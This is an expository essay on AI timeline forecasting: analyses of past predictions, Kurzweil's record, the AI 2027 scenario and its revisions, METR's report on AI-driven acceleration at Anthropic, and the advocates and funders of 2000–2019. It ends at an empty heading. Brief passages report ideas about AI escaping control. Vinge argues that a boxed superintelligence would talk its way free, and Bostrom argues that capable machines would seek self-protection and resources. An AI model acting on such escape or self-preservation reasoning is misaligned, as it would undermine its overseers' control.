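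The law probably seems true because of the twenty-year horizon. A 58-year-old who predicts AI in twenty years expects it at age 78, which looks like wishful thinking, but a 30-year-old who makes the same prediction expects it at 50. AI Impacts later checked whether older people gave shorter forecasts, as they would if the law were true, and found a correlation of −0.017 between age and forecast length, effectively zero.

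AI Impacts also corrected the data. It dropped unsuitable entries and replaced the single year with two: the last year by which a statement implied that human-level AI was still unlikely, and the first by which it implied that AI was more likely than not. The medians were 2033 and 2037. Armstrong and Sotala's result on expertise looked weaker after this work, because their expert group combined AGI researchers with mainstream AI researchers, which hid the fact that the AGI researchers gave earlier dates. The six predictions made before 1980 also seemed to give systematically shorter timelines than the later ones, although six is a very small number.

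### How much earlier volunteered dates are

Armstrong and Sotala found that survey answers gave later dates than volunteered statements. AI Impacts objected that all the survey answers in that comparison came from Michie's poll, while most of the statements were decades newer. It instead compared several surveys with statements by similar kinds of people, and estimated that the surveys gave dates zero to twenty years later, or roughly ten at the median.

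The gap between published statements and surveys measures publication and selection bias. People who expect AI soon have more reason to write about it, and editors have more reason to print them. AI Impacts called the comparison rough and did not control for most differences between the groups. Surveys have their own biases and may also be too optimistic, so the gap shows only how much more optimistic published statements are than surveys.

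In the early 1970s, *Life* reported that Minsky expected a machine of average human intelligence by 1978 at the latest. The median respondent in Michie's 1972 poll expected it to take fifty years, so the field's reputation for wild optimism at the time rests mainly on public statements by a few famous people.

A ten-year correction matters much more for a forecast of 2030 than for a forecast of 2060. The figure also comes from a period when most forecasts were for dates decades away, and nobody has repeated the comparison with the much shorter forecasts published since 2023.

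### Grading Kurzweil

Kurzweil is unusual in having published enough clearly dated predictions for others to calculate a success rate. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), one of the books through which he popularized the idea of rapid progress towards superintelligence, lists short statements about life in 2009, 2019 and later years.

Ray Kurzweil graded his own predictions for 2009 in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010). Of the 147, he judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. Counting the first two groups as successes gives a success rate of 86%.

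In 2013 Armstrong asked for volunteers on two web forums to grade the same list, which he had divided into 172 statements. Nine people rated statements on a five-point scale from true to false, each in a different random order, making 531 ratings in total. Armstrong concluded that the predictions were about evenly divided between right and wrong, which he thought was pretty good for a ten-year forecast.

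Kurzweil and the volunteers graded his predictions differently because many are open to interpretation. He predicted that a supercomputer would reach 20 million billion calculations a second by 2009, and no single machine did. Kurzweil replied that he considered Google's network of computers a giant supercomputer, and that it could reach that speed. Someone with no stake in the answer is less likely to read the prediction that way. Graders can also disagree about a prediction that a product will be common, since one may only require it to be on sale while another requires it to be in most homes.

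Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019, with 105 statements and 34 volunteers, and the results were much worse. More than half of the ratings were outright "false". The errors grew with time, although one might have expected long-term trends to be easier to predict than the details of a single decade. The statements are mostly about consumer technology, and many depend on the same assumptions about the price of computing, so a good or bad score is only indirect evidence about Kurzweil's dates for human-level AI (2029) and for what he calls the singularity (2045).

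### AI 2027 and its revisions

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, provides the best recent record of forecasters changing their minds in public. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and quickly become superintelligent. The story is based on separate numerical forecasts that readers can consult, as Daniel Filan explains in his AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). Lifland, who co-wrote the story, said in the interview that any specific detail was unlikely to come true. He recalled that the team had put the probability of AIs adopting the particular goals in the story at perhaps 10% or 20%.

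The date in *AI 2027* was the writers' mode, the single most likely year for superintelligence, but most readers took it as their median, the date by which they thought superintelligence was as likely as not. The median can be much later. Someone who gives 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029 and spreads the rest over later years has a mode of 2027 and a median of 2030 or later. Scott Alexander, a co-author, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 before publication, and that the rest of the team had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. He suggested treating the story as roughly the 80th percentile for speed. In *My AI Opinions*, a later post also on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gave a 50% chance that AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs would arrive by 2034.

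The table covers the two members of the group whose medians are on record throughout. The milestones change between rows. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. The group wrote in 2026 that a superhuman coder is similar but somewhat harder to build. A superhuman AI researcher is an AI that the company would rather keep than all of its human researchers.

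| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo); superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
| End of 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

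AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because it predicted that AI would speed up research less before that point. In January 2026 The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that the group had delayed its "doom timeline" and now expected superintelligence in 2034. Kokotajlo said that the group's timelines had already been longer than 2027 at publication and were now "a bit longer still". According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, the group complained that several newspapers had made the change look bigger than it was by comparing its old modes with its new medians.

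Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates back toward the present, partly because METR had published better measurements showing faster growth in the length of task that AI can complete, and new models had stayed on that faster trend. Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the task length he thought an automated coder would need to handle, at 80% reliability, from three years of human work to one. This last change was a judgement about how hard the target is, and he made it because Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

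### What drives the group's dates

By August 2026 the group had stopped relying mainly on time horizons, because nobody knows what task length would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite length would. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways to estimate the date. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company as models improve. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers.

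The simplest version of the uplift method tracks uplift minus 1, because an uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, and assumes that this quantity doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings (log₂ 19). At five months each, that is about 21 months, ending in May 2028. The full model also lets AI speed up its own improvement. With all three methods combined and a small adjustment, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027.

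The starting uplift is very uncertain. Kokotajlo took 1.04 as roughly a lower bound. It came from a METR experiment that found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff had reported a fourfold speedup in an internal survey in April. Starting from 1.04 with the same doubling time, the simple model reaches 20 in the spring of 2030. Starting from 4, with the 3.5-month doubling time that the group derived from Anthropic's surveys, it reaches 20 in May 2027. Those surveys are hard to compare, because the earlier one reported the median of thirty heavy users and the later one an average.

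The three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which he took as a reason for more confidence. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, since the same person chose the inputs for all three. AI Futures Project acknowledged that its members might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and said they had tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs. Lifland kept a median more than two years later than Kokotajlo's, partly because he expected the model to contain mistakes he hadn't found. He had made the same adjustment in 2025, when the earlier model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder and he said 2030. In August 2026 he still thought 2030 looked more accurate.

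### How *AI 2027* has done so far

The story is detailed enough to check against events, and the group has done so itself. Early in 2026 it estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the story's pace, and in August it estimated 70% to 90%. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because in August it dropped some old predictions about benchmarks and computing power. The group judged that the story had been right about coding automation in early 2026 and about how far Chinese models would lag. It judged that the story had wrongly predicted that China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026 and that the leading American company would be secure against criminal syndicates and insiders. By its account, the biggest numerical error was in predicting how prominent AI would be in public opinion.

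A critic on the blog Second Thoughts pointed out that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction. Uplift, which matters most for the story's claim that AI will speed up AI research, was only 17% of the predicted level. One of the group replied that the leading company's revenue, then at 80% of the prediction, had since exceeded it. The reply has some merit, because revenue does measure whether customers find AI useful. But the dispute was about the uplift figure, and customers can pay a lot for a useful tool that does little to speed up research.

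Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, scored a wider range of forecasters in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He ranked *AI 2027* among the most accurate, though its story had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and AI researchers somewhat less. Todd also scored his own forecasts, including one that AI would reach 97% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in 2030. The best score was already 94% by September 2026.

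Todd's evidence is mostly benchmark scores and revenue. He agrees that AI has not yet had large effects on employment or economic growth, which is what most forecasters expected. So the finding that people were too cautious applies to AI's test scores and revenue over about eighteen months.

### The November 2026 forecasts

On 5 November 2026 METR published the results of an eleven-week investigation inside Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's internal capability index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Human researchers remained in control, and AI mostly acted as an assistant. METR judged overall that progress had roughly doubled in speed, though anything from 1.3 to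 3 times was plausible, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast, a figure they reached by counting 80% of a 0.9 increase in speed. That put progress five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive in the group, had put the chance of a speedup that large by November at under 4%. All of the writers now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

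Their methods gave dates within a fairly narrow range. A straight-line extrapolation of "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments, gave July or September 2027. An extrapolation of self-reported uplift gave mid-2028. When they ran their existing model and kept only the simulated futures with a 1.7-times speedup in November 2026, the median was February 2027. Also requiring that the speedup had been only 1.2 times in May moved the median later, because fewer of the remaining futures had such rapid growth.

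A surprising measurement may not justify a large change to a forecast. If the model gave an event a 4% chance, the model may have been wrong, but the measurement may also have been too high, and METR's range went down to 1.3. Outsiders can't easily check which is true. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic redacted most of METR's reasoning for the 80% figure, including the majority of the evidence METR found most convincing.

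The forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development substantially. The writers argue that companies should slow down, and want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If their advice is followed, the forecast will never be tested. The group first stated a similar condition clearly in August, so its older dates may include some allowance for government intervention.

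### What the critics dispute

The technology writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, accepts that forecasts like these have often been very accurate about benchmarks, but argues that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in real work. He uses data that OpenAI and Google have published on their staff's use of AI to calculate that models succeed 80% of the time at real research tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations of METR's chart give task lengths 33 and 41 times greater, and the original *AI 2027* forecast was too high by a factor of more than 100.

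Naam recognizes that exponential growth can close a hundredfold gap quickly, since it takes fewer than seven doublings, or a little over two years at four months per doubling. His stronger point is that OpenAI's internal task length grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either forecast implied, so the gap was widening. This matters most for the group's April forecasts, which relied on time horizons. The November forecast relies on METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving its models, and models that handle only short tasks could still speed up research a good deal if staff hand them many. But Naam's data make it harder to believe that models will soon run the research without those staff.

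A related dispute concerns whether the acceleration can feed itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out the condition that Good's argument for an intelligence explosion left out. They ask how much faster researchers would find new algorithms if existing algorithms became 1% better, with the number of researchers and the amount of computing power held fixed. Part of the effect is direct, because past discoveries make the next one easier or harder. The rest passes through AI, because better algorithms make more capable models, which help to find further algorithms:

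total effect = direct effect + (effect of algorithms on AI capability × effect of AI capability on new discoveries)

If the total is above 1, progress accelerates without new inputs. If it is below 1, progress slows unless companies keep adding people and chips. For example, if the direct effect is 0.4 and the loop through AI adds 0.5, the total is 0.9 and progress eventually slows. If the loop adds 0.7, the total is 1.1 and progress speeds up.

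Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the condition holds if each extra point on Epoch's index of AI capability makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They put the current figure at about 9%, based on the speedups that engineers report, but they call this a rough calculation and note that the figure has been rising. Two of the paper's nine authors, including the lead author, work at METR, and the paper appeared seven weeks before METR's report on Anthropic. Anthropic can be improving twice as fast as before without having passed the threshold, because it kept adding computing power throughout the period METR measured.

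In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi agreed with the direction of the group's change but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%. He also thought that people who changed their minds sharply in November should have done so months earlier, since OpenAI and Anthropic had been describing the acceleration all along.

### Company leaders and sceptics

The heads of AI companies make many of the most widely quoted predictions. The table lists some of their predicted dates alongside those of well-known sceptics.

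| Who | When | Date given | What would have to exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI | April 2024 | Probably 2025, or within two years | AI smarter than the smartest human |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | October 2024 | Possibly as early as 2026 | AI smarter than a Nobel prize winner in most relevant fields |
| Yann LeCun, then at Meta | October 2024 | Perhaps a decade away | AI that remembers, reasons and plans as well as people |
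| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | March 2025 | Five to ten years away | AI with all the cognitive abilities of people |
| Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI | October 2025 | About a decade away | AI that can do economically valuable work as well as people |
| Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind | October 2026 | 12 to 18 months away | Superintelligence |

Musk's prediction failed. Amodei's could hardly be proved wrong, since he said only that such AI might come as early as 2026 and might take much longer. Hassabis, who runs a leading laboratory, and LeCun, who is known as a sceptic, gave overlapping dates. LeCun disputes the method, because he doubts that language models can lead to human-level AI. Even the sceptics in this table expected human-level AI well before 2050, the median year given by the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel.

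Turner told an audience in India that models were already superintelligent in many ways at mathematics but still lacked common sense, according to NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away*. OpenAI's public target, which is narrower than superintelligence, is to have by March 2028 an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment. Google's leaders have described the process without giving a date. According to therandomarchivist's blog post *2027*, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said on 14 October 2026 that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", meaning recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors.

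Todd suggests, as a rule of thumb for leaders' short-term claims, that something predicted to happen in six months will usually happen in six to eighteen. The AI Forecast Ledger is stricter, and marks as missed both Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code in 2025 and the prediction by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The two assessments are compatible, because a prediction that comes true up to a year late fits Todd's rule but still misses its date.

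Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the industry's claims, has often declined to give a date. He called *AI 2027* science fiction. Late in 2024 he accepted a bet with Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, on ten tasks that include writing Pulitzer-quality books and making Nobel-quality discoveries. Marcus pays $2,000 to charity if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, and Brundage pays $20,000 if it can't. These odds favour Marcus if he thinks AI has less than a 91% chance of succeeding, so the bet is weak evidence of how sceptical he is.

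Marcus and most other forecasters have underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted rapid progress on unsolved problems, which Marcus called "pure fantasy". Researchers in AI Impacts' 2024 survey expected AI to solve a long-standing problem like those of the Millennium Prize around 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium problems, although Todd notes that formal validation could take years. Todd had given such a solution a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

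After METR's November report, several people publicly admitted they had been wrong. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, published in Defense One on 19 November, Croxton (2026) reported that experts now thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as the following year. Some of METR's own staff had not expected substantial acceleration, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026. Because these people had made their earlier views public, their change of mind is better evidence than an early date from someone new. But a headline about experts who were wrong leaves out any who read the same report and kept their earlier dates.

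## What writers and advocates did, 2000 to 2019

Several of the people behind those predictions wanted readers to act on them. Between 2000 and 2019 a small number of writers, organizers and donors, many with ties to Silicon Valley, tried to persuade the public and scientists to take superintelligence seriously. Some claimed it would come soon, while others claimed only that it would matter enormously whenever it came, so people should start preparing early. Listeners easily confused these claims, although even a good argument that superintelligence would matter is not evidence that it would come soon.

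### Two warnings built on faster computers

Most later writers drew on Vernor Vinge's essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), written for a NASA symposium. Vinge used "singularity" for the moment when machines smarter than people begin to drive progress, after which he thought all existing models of the future would fail. In the sceptical essay *Will AI kill us all* (2026), the Princeton mathematician Klainerman traces today's extinction warnings back to a 1983 piece in which Vinge compared the event to the centre of a black hole.

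Vinge gave specific dates, 2005 to 2030, because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years for the past thirty years. He based them largely on the steady growth of computer power. He reported that most participants at a 1992 workshop thought hardware would match the human brain in ten to forty years. Some thought the largest computers were already within a factor of 1,000. Others suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people assumed, which could leave machines short by a factor of ten billion. If computers double in power every eighteen months, the smaller gap closes in 15 years and the larger one in 50. Counting from 1992, that means 2007 or 2042, depending on how much computing a neuron does, which nobody knew.

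Unusually, Vinge also described what readers would see if he was wrong. Hardware growth would level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design of ever more complex chips, and nothing would ever "wake up". Single-processor speeds did stall in the mid-2000s, but manufacturers kept adding capacity by running many processors side by side.

Vinge thought superintelligent machines might cause human extinction and that trying to prevent them was hopeless, since any country that banned them would only ensure that another built them first. He also thought that confining such a machine would fail, because a mind running a million times faster than its guards would have years of its own time to devise helpful advice that also set it free. He did not ask for money or found an organization. His main practical suggestion was to put more effort into combining people with computers,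 for instance by letting mixed teams enter chess tournaments.

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, reached a wider audience with *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), a long *Wired* article. He traced his alarm to the autumn of 1998, when he heard Ray Kurzweil argue in a hotel bar that people would become robots or merge with them. Joy had thought of such robots as science fiction. Kurzweil gave him part of the unpublished book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which included a passage about people gradually becoming dependent on machines that they could no longer safely switch off. Joy saw some merit in its reasoning and was disturbed to learn that Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, had written it.

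Joy had designed microprocessors, and until 1999 he had expected the regular doubling of chip performance to run into physical limits around 2010. Then a physicist told him that electronics built from single molecules had become practical. Joy extended the trend to 2030, which gave machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. He wrote that this seemed to make an intelligent robot possible by then, but he gave no probability. He also admitted that he had never felt he was designing an intelligent machine in his own work, so his date rests on hardware and on what Kurzweil and Moravec had written about the other requirements.

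Most of the article is about danger rather than dates. Joy grouped robotics with genetic engineering and nanotechnology because all three could produce things that copy themselves, so a small group or a single accident could do enormous harm. He wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous lines of work. His fears about engineered diseases do not depend on any forecast about AI.

That July Karin (2000), who directed an American supercomputing partnership, wrote that the article was "getting a lot of buzz" and that Joy had repeated his concerns on CNN and at the Aspen Institute. Kurzweil recalled a year later that organizers often paired him with Joy as the optimist and the pessimist. He usually ended up defending Joy's claim that the technology was feasible, once against a Nobel laureate who thought self-replicating nanomachines were a century away. Audiences heard two famous technologists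 disagree about whether the future would be good but agree that the technology was close. Joy had taken much of his view of the timing from Kurzweil, so their agreement added little evidence.

### Kurzweil's arithmetic

Kurzweil was a celebrity by 2000. In MIT Technology Review's *Intelligent Machines* (2000), he joked about the "media frenzy" that had followed *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He explained his reasoning in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), an essay that begins by promising readers $40 trillion for understanding it.

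Kurzweil argued that people misjudge the future because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks like a straight line, so they assume that today's pace will continue. He believed that the pace of progress doubles every decade, since engineers use each generation of tools to make the next. He also argued that when one technology reaches its limits, another replaces it, so he expected computing to keep growing even after transistors stopped shrinking, which he thought would happen by 2019. His best evidence was a plot of the speed per $1,000 of 49 machines from across the twentieth century. That figure had doubled every three years up to 1950, then every two years, and by 2001 it was doubling every year.

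From this he concluded that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2000. That figure follows if the pace doubles at the start of each decade, because the ten decades then contribute 20, 40, 80 and so on up to 10,240 years' worth. If the pace grows smoothly, the total is closer to 15,000. The larger problem is that nobody has a way to measure a year of progress. The price of computing can be measured, but doubling the speed of a chip doesn't double the rate at which people discover how minds work.

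Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) contains the dates for which he is best known. In a set of questions and answers about it, he explained how he got to human-level AI:

- A computer needs about 10¹⁶ calculations per second to do what a brain does, though some estimates are 100 times lower.
- Supercomputers would reach that speed around 2010, and it would cost about $1,000 by 2020.
- Brain scanning would provide working models of every region of the brain by the mid-2020s.
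- Engineers would use those models to build machines that match human intelligence by the end of the 2020s.

The date for the singularity, 2045, comes from a separate calculation. As AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs it, Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s and 10²⁶ by the mid-2040s. He also expected the world to be spending about $10¹² a year on computing by then, so a single year's purchases would add 10³⁵ calculations per second. Ten billion human brains, at 10¹⁶ each, perform 10²⁶. The machines bought in 2045 would therefore have a billion times the capacity of all human brains, a change Kurzweil considered profound enough to call the singularity.

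Computing capacity would have to grow a billionfold, from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶, in about fifteen years. Kurzweil notes that yearly doubling takes thirty years to produce that much growth. At that rate the date moves into the 2060s, so 2045 holds only if the doubling keeps getting faster. The calculation also treats raw computing capacity as intelligence, so it doesn't allow for delays caused by software.

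A Japanese supercomputer passed 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2011, about when Kurzweil said one would. Prices fell more slowly than he expected. In 2020 a graphics card costing $1,500 did roughly 4 × 10¹³ calculations per second by the usual count, so $1,000 bought several hundred times less than he had predicted. Even if machines match people by 2029, the date he gave, he will have been largely wrong about how, because neuroscientists still have no working model of the whole human brain and the leading AI systems came from training large neural networks on huge amounts of data.

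In Appendix L to one of his books, the historian Michael Bess objects that exponential growth can't last in practice and that Kurzweil's reasoning becomes absurd if followed literally. Kurzweil had said that the world would make twenty years' worth of progress in the fourteen years to 2014 and as much again in the next seven. If the time kept halving, 14 + 7 + 3.5 and so on would add up to 28, and infinite progress would be complete by 2028. But in Kurzweil's model the pace of progress doubles every decade, which does not halve the time at each step. The third block of twenty years' progress would take about four and a half years, the next about three and a half, and progress would always stay finite. Kurzweil acknowledged in 2001 that the curve has no mathematical break and only seems to have one to people living through it. The halving is a loose summary of his model, but it is easy to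 remember and repeat.

Reporters repeated Kurzweil's dates more readily than his reasoning for them. The *Los Angeles Times*' 2006 review, *Futurist Sees Machines, Humans Merging in 2045*, opened with the year. *Time* magazine put it in the headline of its 2011 profile, *2045*, which quoted Bill Gates calling Kurzweil the best person he knew at predicting the future of AI. Kurzweil has kept to 2029 and 2045, including in his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*. He didn't change these dates during the slow years for AI before 2012 or the fast ones afterwards, so either he is very well calibrated or he is not taking new developments into account.

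### An institute with a target date

On January 1, 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky, then twenty, published *The Plan to Singularity*, a work plan in which programmers would write an AI somewhat less able than a person but able to redesign itself. It would then improve until it passed human ability. He set a target of 2010, preferably 2005, and stated that this was "not the most likely date". He set a deadline because he feared that somebody would use nanotechnology to destroy humanity, and he wanted a friendly superhuman mind to exist first. People have since mistakenly cited 2005 as a failed prediction of his.

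In the plan's section on persuasion, Yudkowsky wanted to give the full message to internet tycoons and programmers and a milder one to science-fiction fans and readers of *Wired*. He thought the safest path needed rich believers in Silicon Valley, no interference from politicians and no television fad. He also wrote that supporters should be ready to oppose AI regulation or, if it passed, to evade it, if necessary by moving the project to Australia or China.

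Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000 to speed up progress towards machines smarter than people. The institute, called MIRI since 2013, says in its own history that within three years Yudkowsky had realized such machines might not share human values. It then turned most of its research to that problem, and by 2026 it was calling for all AI development to stop until somebody solved it. Yudkowsky once planned to avoid regulation but now leads one of the strictest campaigns for it. He has told readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person.

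From 2006 to 2012 the institute ran the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference it had founded with Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. The speakers included doubters such as the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter in 2006 and the roboticist Rodney Brooks in 2007. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who were starting the AI company DeepMind, used the 2010 conference to meet Thiel, who became one of their first investors.

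Over the same years Yudkowsky wrote hundreds of blog posts about reasoning, ethics and AI, which led to the community site LessWrong in 2009. Its members practised assigning probabilities to their beliefs and updating them, and several of the forecasters described earlier learned to do this there or in related communities. Outsiders often assumed that Yudkowsky was repeating Kurzweil. The journalist John Horgan admits in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* that he believed this when he interviewed Yudkowsky in 2008, and that the interview went badly.

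Yudkowsky had tried to clear up the confusion in 2007 by separating three ideas that were all called the singularity. Kurzweil's is that progress follows smooth accelerating curves, and it is the only one of the three that lets people predict dates. Vinge's is that nobody can predict events once minds smarter than ours are making them. Good's is that a mind able to improve itself would set off an intelligence explosion, but someone can fully accept his argument and still believe the explosion is two centuries away.

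### Books, warnings and a letter, 2014 and 2015

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) became a bestseller. In the preface, Bostrom wrote that superintelligence seemed somewhat likely to arrive this century but that nobody knew for sure, though the book is often remembered as a prediction of imminent AI. He thought the medians from his own surveys were too confident, as Dafoe and Russell later reminded Etzioni, and he considered two decades a suspiciously convenient timeframe for forecasters.

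The book concentrates on what happens afterwards. Bostrom wrote the speed of a takeoff as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the next improvement is. If recalcitrance stays constant and the system itself does most of the work, that effort grows in proportion to its intelligence, and growth is exponential. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one. He also argued that a machine with almost any final goal would have reason to protect itself and acquire resources, so a capable one with a badly chosen goal could be fatal. These arguments do not depend on when superintelligence arrives.

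The physicist Stephen Hawking, with Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, had already written in a British newspaper that spring that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. Müller and Bostrom quote the passage in the introduction to their survey, though their respondents had answered before it appeared. In December Hawking told the BBC, without giving a year, that full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race.

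Elon Musk recommended Bostrom's book in August 2014, adding that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and told an audience at MIT in October that developing it was like summoning a demon. In November he added a timeline in a comment on the website Edge, putting the risk of something seriously dangerous happening within five years, or ten at most. He said that people without direct exposure to companies like DeepMind, in which he had invested, had no idea how fast AI was advancing. The comment soon disappeared from the site. Bostrom's book contains no similar forecast, though the two men's names usually appeared together. The following January, Gates said on Reddit that he expected machines to do many jobs first and to become intelligent enough to be a concern a few decades later.

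That same month Tim Urban published a two-part essay, *The AI Revolution*, on his illustrated blog *Wait But Why*. Musk recommended it, and it introduced many readers to the subject. Urban started from Kurzweil's accelerating curves, including the sequence of fourteen years and then seven. He then presented the years for 10%, 50% and 90% probability in Müller and Bostrom's survey as the experts' optimistic, realistic and pessimistic guesses.

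The survey did not give a date for superintelligence, so Urban also estimated one. Respondents had given the chances that it would arrive within two years and within thirty years of human-level machines, and from these he estimated that it had an even chance of arriving within about twenty years. He added this to 2040 and described 2060 as the view of the median expert, which overstates the chance in the same way as McAleese's sum. If the two periods are independent and each probability rises in a straight line between the surveyed points, the chance of superintelligence by 2060 is a little over 40%. Urban's error was therefore modest, and he said openly that the twenty years was his own estimate. He gave less attention to who the respondents were.

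Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn helped set up the Future of Life Institute in 2014. In January 2015 the institute brought together AI researchers from universities and companies and people worried about long-term risk at a meeting in Puerto Rico, closed to the press. In a poll there, the median guess for human-level AI was 2045, but some participants expected it to take hundreds of years.

The open letter from the meeting called for research on making AI robust and beneficial. Its signatories, who included LeCun, Hassabis, Hinton and thousands of others, wrote that AI systems must do what people want. The letter mentioned neither extinction nor a date, and most of the research topics attached to it applied to ordinary software, though some headlines were about protecting mankind from machines. Many AI researchers were probably willing to sign because the text was so mild, which also means their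 signatures can't show that they expected superintelligence soon.

In 2017 the institute held a second meeting, at Asilomar in California, and drew up 23 principles. One of them is that, because there is no consensus, people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. A broad group of researchers was not prepared to say much more than that about timing.

### Who paid for it

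In his plan of 2000, Yudkowsky hoped the cause would become popular with Silicon Valley millionaires, since nonprofits typically get most of their money from a few large donors. It later did, and Thiel gave the Singularity Institute more than $1 million over several years. In January 2015 Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which that summer awarded about $7 million to 37 research projects. One of the smaller awards, just under $50,000, went to Katja Grace for AI Impacts. In December 2015 Musk, Thiel and others pledged $1 billion to found OpenAI. Its founders wrote in the announcement that it was hard to predict when human-level AI might come within reach.

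The largest funder was Open Philanthropy, which gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Holden Karnofsky, who ran it, had published a long criticism of the Singularity Institute on LessWrong in 2012 and declined to recommend it to donors. In 2016 he explained why he now considered AI a priority. He estimated at least a 10% chance that AI as transformative as the industrial revolution would arrive within twenty years. This was a modest early-date claim. It left up to a 90% chance that the work would be premature, so the case for spending rested on how bad the outcome could be if such AI did arrive that soon.

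Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 that year while stating strong reservations about its research. According to the grant write-up, "we" mostly means Karnofsky and two colleagues, so very few people were deciding which parts of the field would grow. By July 2022 the foundation had given MIRI over $14.7 million, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, compared with less than $1.6 million from two other funds that share the foundation's outlook. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

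Money from people who fear AI could bias research towards early dates, since they have more reason to fund researchers who share their worry. That does not mean the recipients gave the dates their donors wanted. MIRI declined to publish a timeline for most of this period, and the AI Impacts survey of 2016 gave 2061 as the date for human-level machines. Sceptics also had rich backers. Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, created the Allen Institute for AI in 2014 and chose Oren Etzioni, who later polled AAAI fellows, to lead it.

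### The case against

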